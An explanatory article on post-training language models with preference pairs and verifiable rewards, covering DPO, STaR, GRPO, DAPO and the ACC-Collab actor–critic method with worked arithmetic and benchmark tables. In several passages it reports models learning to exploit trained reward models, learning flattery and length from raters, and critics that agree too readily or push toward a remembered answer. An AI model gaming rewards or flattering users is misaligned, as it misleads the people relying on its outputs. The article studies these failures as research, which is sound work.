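# Training language models on preference labels that need known correct answers

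## Preference labels and where they come from

A preference label marks which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first, people made the labels by reading both outputs and picking one. When the prompt is a question stored with its correct answer (the known answer), a cheaper method is to have a short program compare each output with that answer and pick the one that matches. This works well for arithmetic, but there is no obvious equivalent for requests for advice, because nobody can store the correct advice.

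### Sampling, reasoning and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same prompt usually gives a different output each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the outputs vary. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the probability of drawing unlikely tokens. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That number is tiny for any long text, so people work with its logarithm.

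Models do better on hard questions if they first write out their steps, called a chain of reasoning or chain of thought. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many did she sell altogether? One sampled output might work out that half of 48 is 24, add that to 48, and answer 72. Another might stop after working out May's sales and answer 24. Pang and colleagues drew 30 outputs per problem from a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used a temperature of 0.8 at first and 1.3 in later rounds, hoping that the higher setting would still produce enough wrong answers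 to learn from.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example outputs; preference fine-tuning, which uses preference labels; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer and supplies the reward. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

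### From pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of two outputs for one prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The label is relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both outputs may be wrong, and a model can still learn something from the less wrong one.

One pair gives only a direction, but many pairs together can fix a scale. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring output 1 to output 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

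$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward model is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it returns a single score for a whole output. The difference between two outputs' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Developers train the model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It can then score outputs that no rater has read.

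Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the language model. The language model samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats with fresh samples. Without a constraint, this training would push the model towards strange text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty from the scores for moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. When the reward model is trained on people's judgements, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

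### The DPO loss

RLHF is laborious because it involves several models at once and constant sampling, and it can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximize reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The exact solution is a model that multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

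Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward. The reward of an output equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the ideal model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But the two outputs in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model serves as its own reward model. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

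$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big), \qquad \rho_w = \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}, \qquad \rho_l = \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. The probability of an output, given the prompt, is $p$ under the model being trained and $p_{\text{ref}}$ under the frozen reference model. The logarithm of each fraction is a log-ratio, ρ. It is zero before training, positive if training has made the output more likely, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The function σ turns the margin into a probability that the preferred output wins, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

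Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, and Pang and colleagues settled on the same value after trying four. If the preferred output has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model) and the rejected output has a log-ratio of −3 (about a twentieth as likely), the margin at this β is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.622, so the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so σ(0) was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

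The margin also affects how strongly each pair changes the parameters. The size of the change is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in the example, and approaches 1 as the model misorders the pair more badly. So training concentrates on the pairs that the model still misorders. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

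Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47 as before, although the preferred output is now less likely than when training began. When Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO on GSM8K, the probability of the preferred solutions did fall during training.

DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, went through a DPO stage, but he thinks most labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. None of this depends on whether a paid rater or a program supplied the labels, because the formula is the same.

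### Who or what decides which output is better

Human raters are the most expensive source. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives a price of $1 to $10 or more per prompt. His textbook describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over perhaps six weeks and much of the early data unusable. In return, human raters can label many kinds of prompts. A person can compare two poems or two letters of condolence after reading a page of instructions.

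Comparisons are less reliable when the outputs are close in quality. Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Raters agreed with one another 65% of the time when the two systems were similar in quality, where chance would give 50%, and 87% of the time when one system was much worse. Raters also have predictable biases. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery of the user's opinions among the features that win votes without making an output better, and a model trained on the votes learns to produce them.

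A model can do the judging instead, either a reward model or a judge model, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to say which output is better. Lambert estimates the cost at under one cent per prompt. In principle, a model can judge the same range of outputs as a person. In the Reddit study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% of the time on the close comparison and 85% on the easy one, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. That is a decent result, although the humans' own agreement on the close pairs was fairly low. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues had to ask it about concision as well.

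Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule understates the noise in AI labels, since he also cites work showing that judge models are inconsistent, as well as partial to their own outputs. Bias is worse for training. Random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of pairs, but if a judge always favors long outputs, the model learns to write long ones. When a reward model provides the labels, its scores are also dependable only for outputs similar to those it learned from.

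One compromise is to split the labeling between a language model and people. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a system in which a language model first labels every pair. A reward model's scores then help to find the pairs that the language model probably mislabeled, and people correct those. According to Lambert, the big labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

When the correct answer is known, a preference label costs almost nothing, because an answer check can supply it. An answer check is a program that finds the final answer in an output and compares it with the stored one. Pang and colleagues made 55,000 to 60,000 preference pairs in each round of training from about 7,500 GSM8K problems, without paying raters. The cost comes earlier, when somebody has to write each question and establish its answer, and Lambert notes that establishing the answers still requires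 people.

Labels made by comparing a solution's final answer with a stored correct answer avoid some human biases, because flattery and length don't affect the comparison. They also have an absolute meaning that a rater's choice lacks, since the preferred output reached the right answer and the rejected one did not. However, the check covers only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel counts as correct, and a clear correct solution gets the same mark as a messy one. The method also works only for problems that have a correct answer to store.

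### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The math problem about Natalia's clips is a checkable task because an answer check can mark any output right or wrong. Other checkable tasks include programming exercises with a test suite and formal proofs that a proof checker can verify.

Suppose a teacher of forty-one writes that she is tired of the classroom and asks whether to retrain as a software developer. One output recommends trying an evening course for six months before resigning. Another says that a gradual change will only prolong the process, and recommends applying for a full-time programme this autumn. Either could be good advice, depending on her savings, the local job market, and whether she dislikes teaching or only her current school, none of which she has mentioned. A rater can still pick one, but a second rater may well pick the other, and neither would be wrong in the way that the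 answer 24 is wrong. Even seeing her life five years later wouldn't settle the question, because nobody would know how the other choice would have turned out. Giving this advice is an open-ended task, meaning one with no single correct output, and so is writing an essay or a research plan. In *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online textbook on the subject, Kian Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

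Open-ended requests often have checkable parts. Lambert's textbook gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Code can check the first letters and produce a preference label from them at no cost, but it can't check whether the poem is good, and the user presumably wanted a good poem.

Preference labels were first used for open-ended tasks. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer," and Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and conversation. Pang and colleagues report that repeated rounds of preference training had mostly brought small gains or even losses on reasoning benchmarks before their work, which built the preference pairs from known answers. The success of that approach raises two questions, and *ACC-Collab* (2024), a method for training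 two models to solve problems by discussion, lists both among its limitations.

The *ACC-Collab* experiments were mainly on question answering, where correct answers are easy to establish, and the results may or may not apply to a task like the teacher's letter. Training on known answers might build general habits of careful reasoning that carry over to advice, or it might just as easily make a model good only at questions that have answers. If the training doesn't carry over, open-ended tasks need some substitute for the known answer.

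It is also unclear whether the gains would carry over to larger models, since the *ACC-Collab* models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model may already do unprompted what the training teaches a small one, which would leave little to gain. But it also samples better outputs to learn from, which could increase the gains.

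## Turning known answers into preference labels

To make preference labels from known answers, a developer needs a starting model, a set of questions with their answers, and an answer check. The loop goes like this:

1. Sample N outputs for each question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each output.
3. Compare it with the known answer, and mark the output 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
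4. Split each question's outputs into correct and wrong ones.
5. Form preference pairs, with a correct output as the preferred one and a wrong output as the rejected one.
6. Train the model on the pairs.
7. Return to step 1 with the new model.

Extracting the answer mostly depends on giving the model the right instructions. For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues told the model to end with "Final answer:" and the number, so that a program could find it. For MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems whose answers are often formulas, they put four worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format. Their program normalized the formulas before comparing them.

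Suppose 26 of 30 outputs on the problem about Natalia's clips end in the correct answer, 72, and four end in something else. To make ten pairs, the program matches the first correct output with the first wrong one, the second with the second, and so on. After using the fourth wrong output, it returns to the first, so each wrong output appears in two or three pairs.

### Training on correct outputs only

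In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of the loop, without preference pairs. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answer each training question with its reasoning written out, then fine-tuned it only on the outputs with correct answers. They sampled again with the improved model and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. In each round, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the newest outputs to avoid overfitting.

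This loop eventually stalls because the model never trains on the questions it can't answer. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct answer in the prompt for each failed question and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. If the new reasoning reached the correct answer, they deleted the hint and added the output to the training data as though the model had found it without help.

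On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday life, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without the hints and to 72.5% with them. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger than GPT-J, fine-tuned to give answers directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without the hints and to 10.7% with them. The small difference is not surprising, because the hints had added just 0.5% of the training questions.

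Zelikman and colleagues point out that their method approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each output's effect on the parameters is multiplied by its reward, so the model learns nothing from wrong outputs.

### Adding the wrong outputs

Pang and colleagues used both kinds of output. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, sampled 30 outputs per GSM8K problem, made 10 pairs per problem and trained with DPO plus one extra term:

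$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred output in tokens. The extra term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, which is the preferred output's average log-probability per token with the sign reversed. It falls as that output becomes more likely. The researchers set its weight α to 1 after trying four values. The reference model in the DPO part was the previous round's model, and each round used only newly sampled outputs.

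They ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, with one output per question. The two comparison methods had one round of training.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on correct outputs only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
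| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the extra term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The second row is equivalent to one round of STaR without hints. On GSM8K it beat the 63.5% reached by fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written solutions.

The wrong outputs matter because correct and wrong solutions to the same problem share a format, a tone and usually most of their steps. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the correct outputs alone, the probability of the wrong ones also rose and ended up close to that of the correct ones. Training with pairs separated the two probabilities. Pang and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for why pairs gave higher scores, but it is consistent with the increase from 65.2% to 73.1% on GSM8K.

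The likelihood term keeps raising the probability of the correct solution, which plain DPO can lower. Fine-tuning on the correct outputs first and then running plain DPO did not replace the term, scoring 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH, which is below the starting model's score. The term mattered much less on ARC, where the same two-step procedure reached 83.5%, against 84.8% for one round with the term. Pang and colleagues don't know whether the term would be needed for pairs sampled from another model.

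Repeating the loop helped more than making extra pairs. Accuracy on GSM8K was 78.0% after two ordinary rounds and 74.8% after a single round with twice as many pairs. But the gains shrank quickly, from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. All four rounds used the same questions, and a model that already answers most of them correctly produces few wrong outputs to pair. This is why the number of pairs on ARC fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000.

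### Rewards in place of pairs

Reinforcement learning replaces these few rounds with much more frequent sampling. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In its version, a correct output earns a fixed reward and a wrong one earns nothing. The Tulu 3 models were trained with PPO, an older algorithm that normally needs a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward an output will get. Training makes the output more likely if it earns more than predicted and less likely if it earns less.

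*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model. It samples a group of outputs to the same question and uses their average reward as the prediction. The rewards in that first experiment came from a trained reward model, with 64 outputs per question, but the formula works equally well with the ones and zeros of an answer check. Each output gets an advantage:

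$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Suppose three of eight outputs are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. A correct output's advantage is (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a wrong output's is (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Training raises the probability of every token in the three correct outputs and lowers that of every token in the five wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. The algorithm also limits how far one batch of outputs can shift the probabilities.

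Nobody forms any pairs here, but the comparison between correct and wrong outputs is still present. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 1 and 0, the first update on a fresh group with $k$ correct outputs out of $N$ is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of the parameter changes that would make each correct output more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the wrong ones. The difference between these averages equals the average difference over all 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong output. So GRPO in effect uses every preference pair in the group at once. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the outputs are correct.

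The best-known application is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. It avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models learn to exploit them. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question, and each batch of 8,192 outputs supplied 16 training steps before the next round, so the full 10,400 steps amount to about 650 rounds and 5.3 million outputs. Pang and colleagues had sampled about 225,000 outputs per round on GSM8K and stopped after four rounds.

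R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this stage of training, which used no human-written solutions. This gain doesn't show that GRPO is better than DPO with the extra term, because the two experiments also used different models and questions and very different amounts of computing.

### When every output gets the same mark

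If all eight outputs are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even though sampling it took as much computing as any other. Preference pairs have the same problem, since a pair needs one correct and one wrong output.

Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly in one attempt. All N outputs are correct with probability $p^N$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of a mixed group is

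$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

| Chance of a correct answer | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% or 95% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 20% or 80% | 83.2% | 97.2% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At N = 16, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time produces a mixed group only about 15% of the time. On average, a developer has to sample almost seven groups, or more than 100 outputs, to get a useful one. The one correct output in such a group has a large advantage, about +3.87, while each of the 15 wrong ones has −0.26. If training on that group raises the model's chance on the question to 5%, more than half of the later groups will be mixed, and progress becomes much faster. Increasing the group size doesn't help if the model never answers the question correctly.

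The formula is symmetrical, so questions that are too easy waste as many groups as questions that are too hard. The waste matters less for any single easy question, because the model has little left to learn from it. But questions become easier for the model as training succeeds, so a set that suits it at the start will contain many useless questions by the end. The developer then has to find harder questions or accept diminishing returns.

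These extremes are common. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with records of how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. On average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much the hard questions count. A group with one correct output in 16 has about half the weight of an evenly split group with the division, and about a quarter without it. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out because its developers thought GRPO gave too much weight to very hard and very easy questions. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, the success rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, each simulated question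 had its own single parameter, so learning one had no effect on the others, whereas in a real language model it would help or harm them.

### How developers deal with the waste

The simplest remedy is to discard the uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. Four other changes, added one at a time, raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%.

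Dynamic sampling can identify a useless group only after generating it. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore predicts each question's difficulty before any sampling and skips those that look too easy or too hard. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises another objection, which is that with a fixed group size, the discarded groups come mostly from the hardest and easiest questions, so the model trains on the ones in the middle. This is a drawback if the aim is to solve problems the model can't yet do. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more samples for hard questions. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct outputs on hard questions.

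A question's current success rate is also a poor predictor of its later success rate. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) first trained a copy of the model briefly on 512 questions and compared success rates on every question before and after. They then favored questions that had moved from nearly impossible to difficult. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and groups of eight, this raised the share of mixed groups on math from 45.8% to 60.7%. Average accuracy on six math tests rose from 37.7% to 39.5%, or to 40.1% when combined with dynamic sampling. The trial run required about 15% more sampling. A gain of two points is useful, but it suggests that wasted groups weren't the main limit on this small model's accuracy.

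Some researchers try to learn from uniform groups as well. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one such method, RL-ZVP, which uses the model's uncertainty about each token to create advantages even when all rewards in a group are equal. Most developers seem to take the easier route of discarding tasks that the model always or never solves, a practice that *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes as routine.

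By 2026, RLVR had spread well beyond math problems. Kyars lists code, proofs, tools and agent environments (simulated settings where a model carries out tasks) as sources of checkable rewards. The same arithmetic applies in these settings, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same loss of signal in models that learn to call software tools. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only prompts that a program could check unambiguously, so its developers didn't need to train a reward model.

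Some training recipes still use preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) kept a DPO stage for its reasoning model because reinforcement learning brought larger improvements after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 pairs for the DPO stage and 105,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, which used a version of GRPO.

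### Where the known answer is needed

GRPO, like DPO, works the same way wherever the marks come from. But developers rely on the known answer at several points:

- They need it to mark every output in every round, which meant millions of comparisons for R1-Zero.
- They may need it to get something out of questions the model fails. Zelikman and colleagues put the answer in the prompt as a hint. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the correct outputs, so that no problem was left without one. ARC has no such solutions, so there they dropped any question that the model never got right.
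- They need it to choose questions. Nobody can tell which ones are too easy or too hard without marking some outputs first, and a program that predicts difficulty has to learn from marked outputs too.
- They need it to decide when to stop. Pang and colleagues held back 1,000 GSM8K training problems and used accuracy on them to pick the best point in each round.
- They need it to score the finished model on a benchmark.

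DeepSeek also used known answers for supervised fine-tuning. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, its researchers sampled several outputs per question and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples for training the final R1 model. When simple rules couldn't grade an output, the researchers used a judge model that was given the reference answer.

The need for a known answer also affects which questions developers use. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite math problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. *DeepSeek-R1* left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. It included 66,000 general prompts, for tasks such as creative writing and role-play, but these had no known answers and needed trained reward models. It used those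 models' rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that the model could learn to exploit them with longer training.

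## Labelling the turns of a discussion between two models

An answer check can mark a finished solution, but much of what two models write when they work on a question together isn't a solution. One model might answer 24 to the problem about Natalia's clips, and the other might point out that the first forgot April's sales. The comment is useful, but it contains no final answer to compare with the stored 72. *ACC-Collab* therefore judges each remark by how the discussion goes afterwards.

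The method uses two copies of one model. The actor answers the question, and the critic comments on the answer. In the next round, the actor sees the question, its previous answer and the comment, and writes a new answer. The critic then comments on the new answer. After five rounds, only the actor's last answer counts.

### The value of a remark

The value of a remark is the probability that the discussion ends in the correct answer once it has reached that remark:

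$$V(z_t) = P(\text{the actor's final answer is } y \mid x, z_t)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the known answer, and $z_t$ is what either model wrote in round $t$. Because this probability can't be calculated exactly, the researchers estimated it by simulating one more round several times from the same remark and counting how often the actor answered correctly. If the actor answers 72 in seven of ten simulated rounds after the critic's comment, the comment has an estimated value of 0.7.

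A comment's value depends partly on the actor, since even a good comment helps little if the actor ignores it. *ACC-Collab* therefore trains the critic first, while the actor stays fixed, and then trains the actor to work with the new critic. The estimate of a comment's value covers only the next round, so it undervalues comments that help two rounds later.

### Guided trajectories

Making preference pairs by sampling many replies at each turn and pairing the most valuable with the least valuable has two drawbacks. A model that rarely gets a question right produces few good replies to choose from, and running separate simulations for every reply takes a lot of compute.

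*ACC-Collab* generates just three replies at each turn. One is the natural reply. For the second, the prompt tells the model to support the known answer, and for the third, it tells the model to support a wrong one. The discussions that result are called guided trajectories, and the *ACC-Collab* slides call the two steered replies "hinted" and "anti-hinted". A program then compares the values:

1. If the hinted reply beats the natural one by at least a threshold ε, the hinted reply becomes the preferred output and the natural reply the rejected one.
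2. Otherwise, if the natural reply beats the anti-hinted one by at least ε, the natural reply becomes the preferred output and the anti-hinted reply the rejected one.
3. If neither gap is large enough, the program discards the turn.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the natural reply has a value of 0.4, the hinted reply 0.8 and the anti-hinted reply 0.3. The hinted reply beats the natural reply by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the two form a pair. The natural reply beats the anti-hinted one by only 0.1, which is too little for a pair. Even if the anti-hinted reply had a value of 0.1, the program would store only the first pair, because it checks the second condition only when the first one fails.

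The threshold removes some of the noise. With ten simulations per reply, the difference between values of 0.4 and 0.3 has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.21, so a gap of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. Even the gap of 0.4 is only about two standard errors.

Training uses DPO with the extra likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used. As in STaR, the training prompt leaves out the hint, so the model learns to produce the hinted reply without seeing the answer. The researchers steered the replies through the prompt because they wanted text different enough from the model's own to teach it something, but not so different that it would be hard to learn.

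### Gains and losses on five benchmarks

The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions:

- BoolQ: about 12,000 yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- MMLU: 15,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- BBH: 5,000 reasoning questions of mixed types.
- SCIQ: 13,000 multiple-choice science questions.
- ARC: 7,000 multiple-choice reasoning questions.

They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with discussions between untrained models, some with assigned personas and some without. They also tried DebateTune, which trains models to win arguments, and DebateGPT, which uses discussions to make training data for a single model.

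Each cell below gives the percentage of correct final answers for untrained discussion (the larger of the two versions tested), *ACC-Collab* after one round of training, and *ACC-Collab* after two rounds, in that order.

| | Llama-3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Gemma-2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.1 / 88.7 / 89.4 | 79.8 / 87.7 / 89.3 | 75.9 / 84.0 / 84.5 |
| MMLU | 63.5 / 64.4 / 68.3 | 56.2 / 61.0 / 67.2 | 57.8 / 51.0 / 55.5 |
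| BBH | 51.4 / 59.3 / 57.4 | 46.2 / 51.9 / 60.1 | 44.9 / 51.3 / 47.5 |
| SCIQ | 92.3 / 95.2 / 94.8 | 85.6 / 90.2 / 90.5 | 90.3 / 91.8 / 90.9 |
| ARC | 87.4 / 88.1 / 86.9 | 82.3 / 84.3 / 85.6 | 84.3 / 85.2 / 84.9 |

One round of training beat untrained discussion in 14 of the 15 cases. The gains on BoolQ were large, and the best competing method for Llama-3 on that benchmark, DebateGPT, reached only 81.5%. There was little to gain on ARC, where Llama-3 went from 87.4% to 88.1% and ordinary fine-tuning reached 87.9%. Gemma-2 lost almost seven points on MMLU and recovered only some of them in the second round. The second round lowered accuracy in six of the 15 cases, so the researchers held out some questions to check whether further training did harm.

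Much of the improvement has little to do with discussion. On BoolQ, the trained actor was already more accurate in its first answer, before the critic had written anything. The researchers also paired each trained model with an untrained partner. For Llama-3 on BoolQ, training only the actor raised the score from 81.1% to 86.7%, training only the critic raised it to 83.4%, and training both raised it to 88.7%, so the actor's training accounts for most of the gain. It also seems to account for most of Gemma-2's loss on MMLU, where the team scored 51.9% with only the actor trained and 56.6% with only the critic trained. Mistral on BBH is an exception, since training only the critic brought the score to 51.8%, almost the same as the 51.9% from training both.

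### What the training did to the discussions

A discussion can reach the right answer through bad arguments. To check for this, the researchers sampled 500 discussions per team that had ended in the right answer and asked GPT-4o to judge whether the steps were correct. After one round of training, the share of steps judged correct was higher than for untrained teams in 12 of the 15 cases. For Mistral on BBH, it rose from 53.8% to 81.8%. For Llama-3 on BBH, it fell from 61.0% to 57.5%, which is within the margin of error, and then to 51.9% after the second round, even though the final answers were more accurate than without training.

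This check is weaker than it looks because it left out every discussion that ended in a wrong answer. On MMLU, Gemma-2's steps appeared to improve from 80.0% to 84.3% while its final answers got worse.

The critic's writing changed noticeably, but the actor's did not. Untrained critics were too agreeable. One question asked how people who had gone through a severe initiation rated the group they joined. The actor wrongly chose "less interesting and enjoyable", and the untrained critic agreed and added a supporting argument. The trained critic correctly argued for the opposite answer. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in untrained models that try to reach a consensus while looking for errors in a text. The stronger model tends to give up its correct judgement, and the pair performs close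 to the average of its two members.

More disagreement is only useful if the critic objects when the actor is wrong. The value estimate should encourage this, since a comment that talks the actor out of a correct answer gets a low value. But the actor was wrong in all the published examples of the critic's comments, so they don't show how often the trained critic objects to correct answers. The trained critic also doesn't catch every mistake. When an actor wrongly chose "a zygote", the critic agreed and ruled out two of the other options.

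The label also rewards a comment for moving the actor to the right answer, whether or not the argument is good. In one example, the trained critic called the actor's justification for option B correct and then argued for option D. In another, it offered reasons why "the correct answer is still (C)", as though it had been given the answer. It may well have learned this from the hinted replies, whose prompts contained the answer.

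### Where the known answer enters

*ACC-Collab* uses the known answer in three places. The guiding prompt contains it, and a developer needs it to choose a wrong answer for the opposite prompt. The value estimate compares every simulated answer with it, and the evaluation uses it to score the trained team.

In an open-ended task like the teacher's letter about retraining, a developer could still prompt one critic to argue for the evening course and another against it. But simulating the next round would produce no value, because nobody could mark the resulting advice as correct.

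Another method for training teams, *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024), leaves the known answer out of the prompts. Its team consists of a generator that answers, a verifier that criticizes the answer and a refiner that writes the final answer. For each question, the team produces three answers, three criticisms of each answer and three refinements of each criticism, which makes 27 refinements. Each refinement is checked against the known answer and marked 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A criticism's value is the average mark of its three refinements, and an answer's value is the average mark of the nine refinements that follow from it. Outputs that score above 0.5 count as good and the rest as bad, and each preference pair consists of a good and a bad output with the same input.

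This method needs no hints, but it provides no training signal for questions where all 27 paths fail. The cutoff at 0.5 is also cruder than a threshold on the difference. Two answers with five and four correct endings out of nine form a pair, even though they differ by only one ending. Two criticisms with three and two correct endings out of three don't form a pair, because both count as good.

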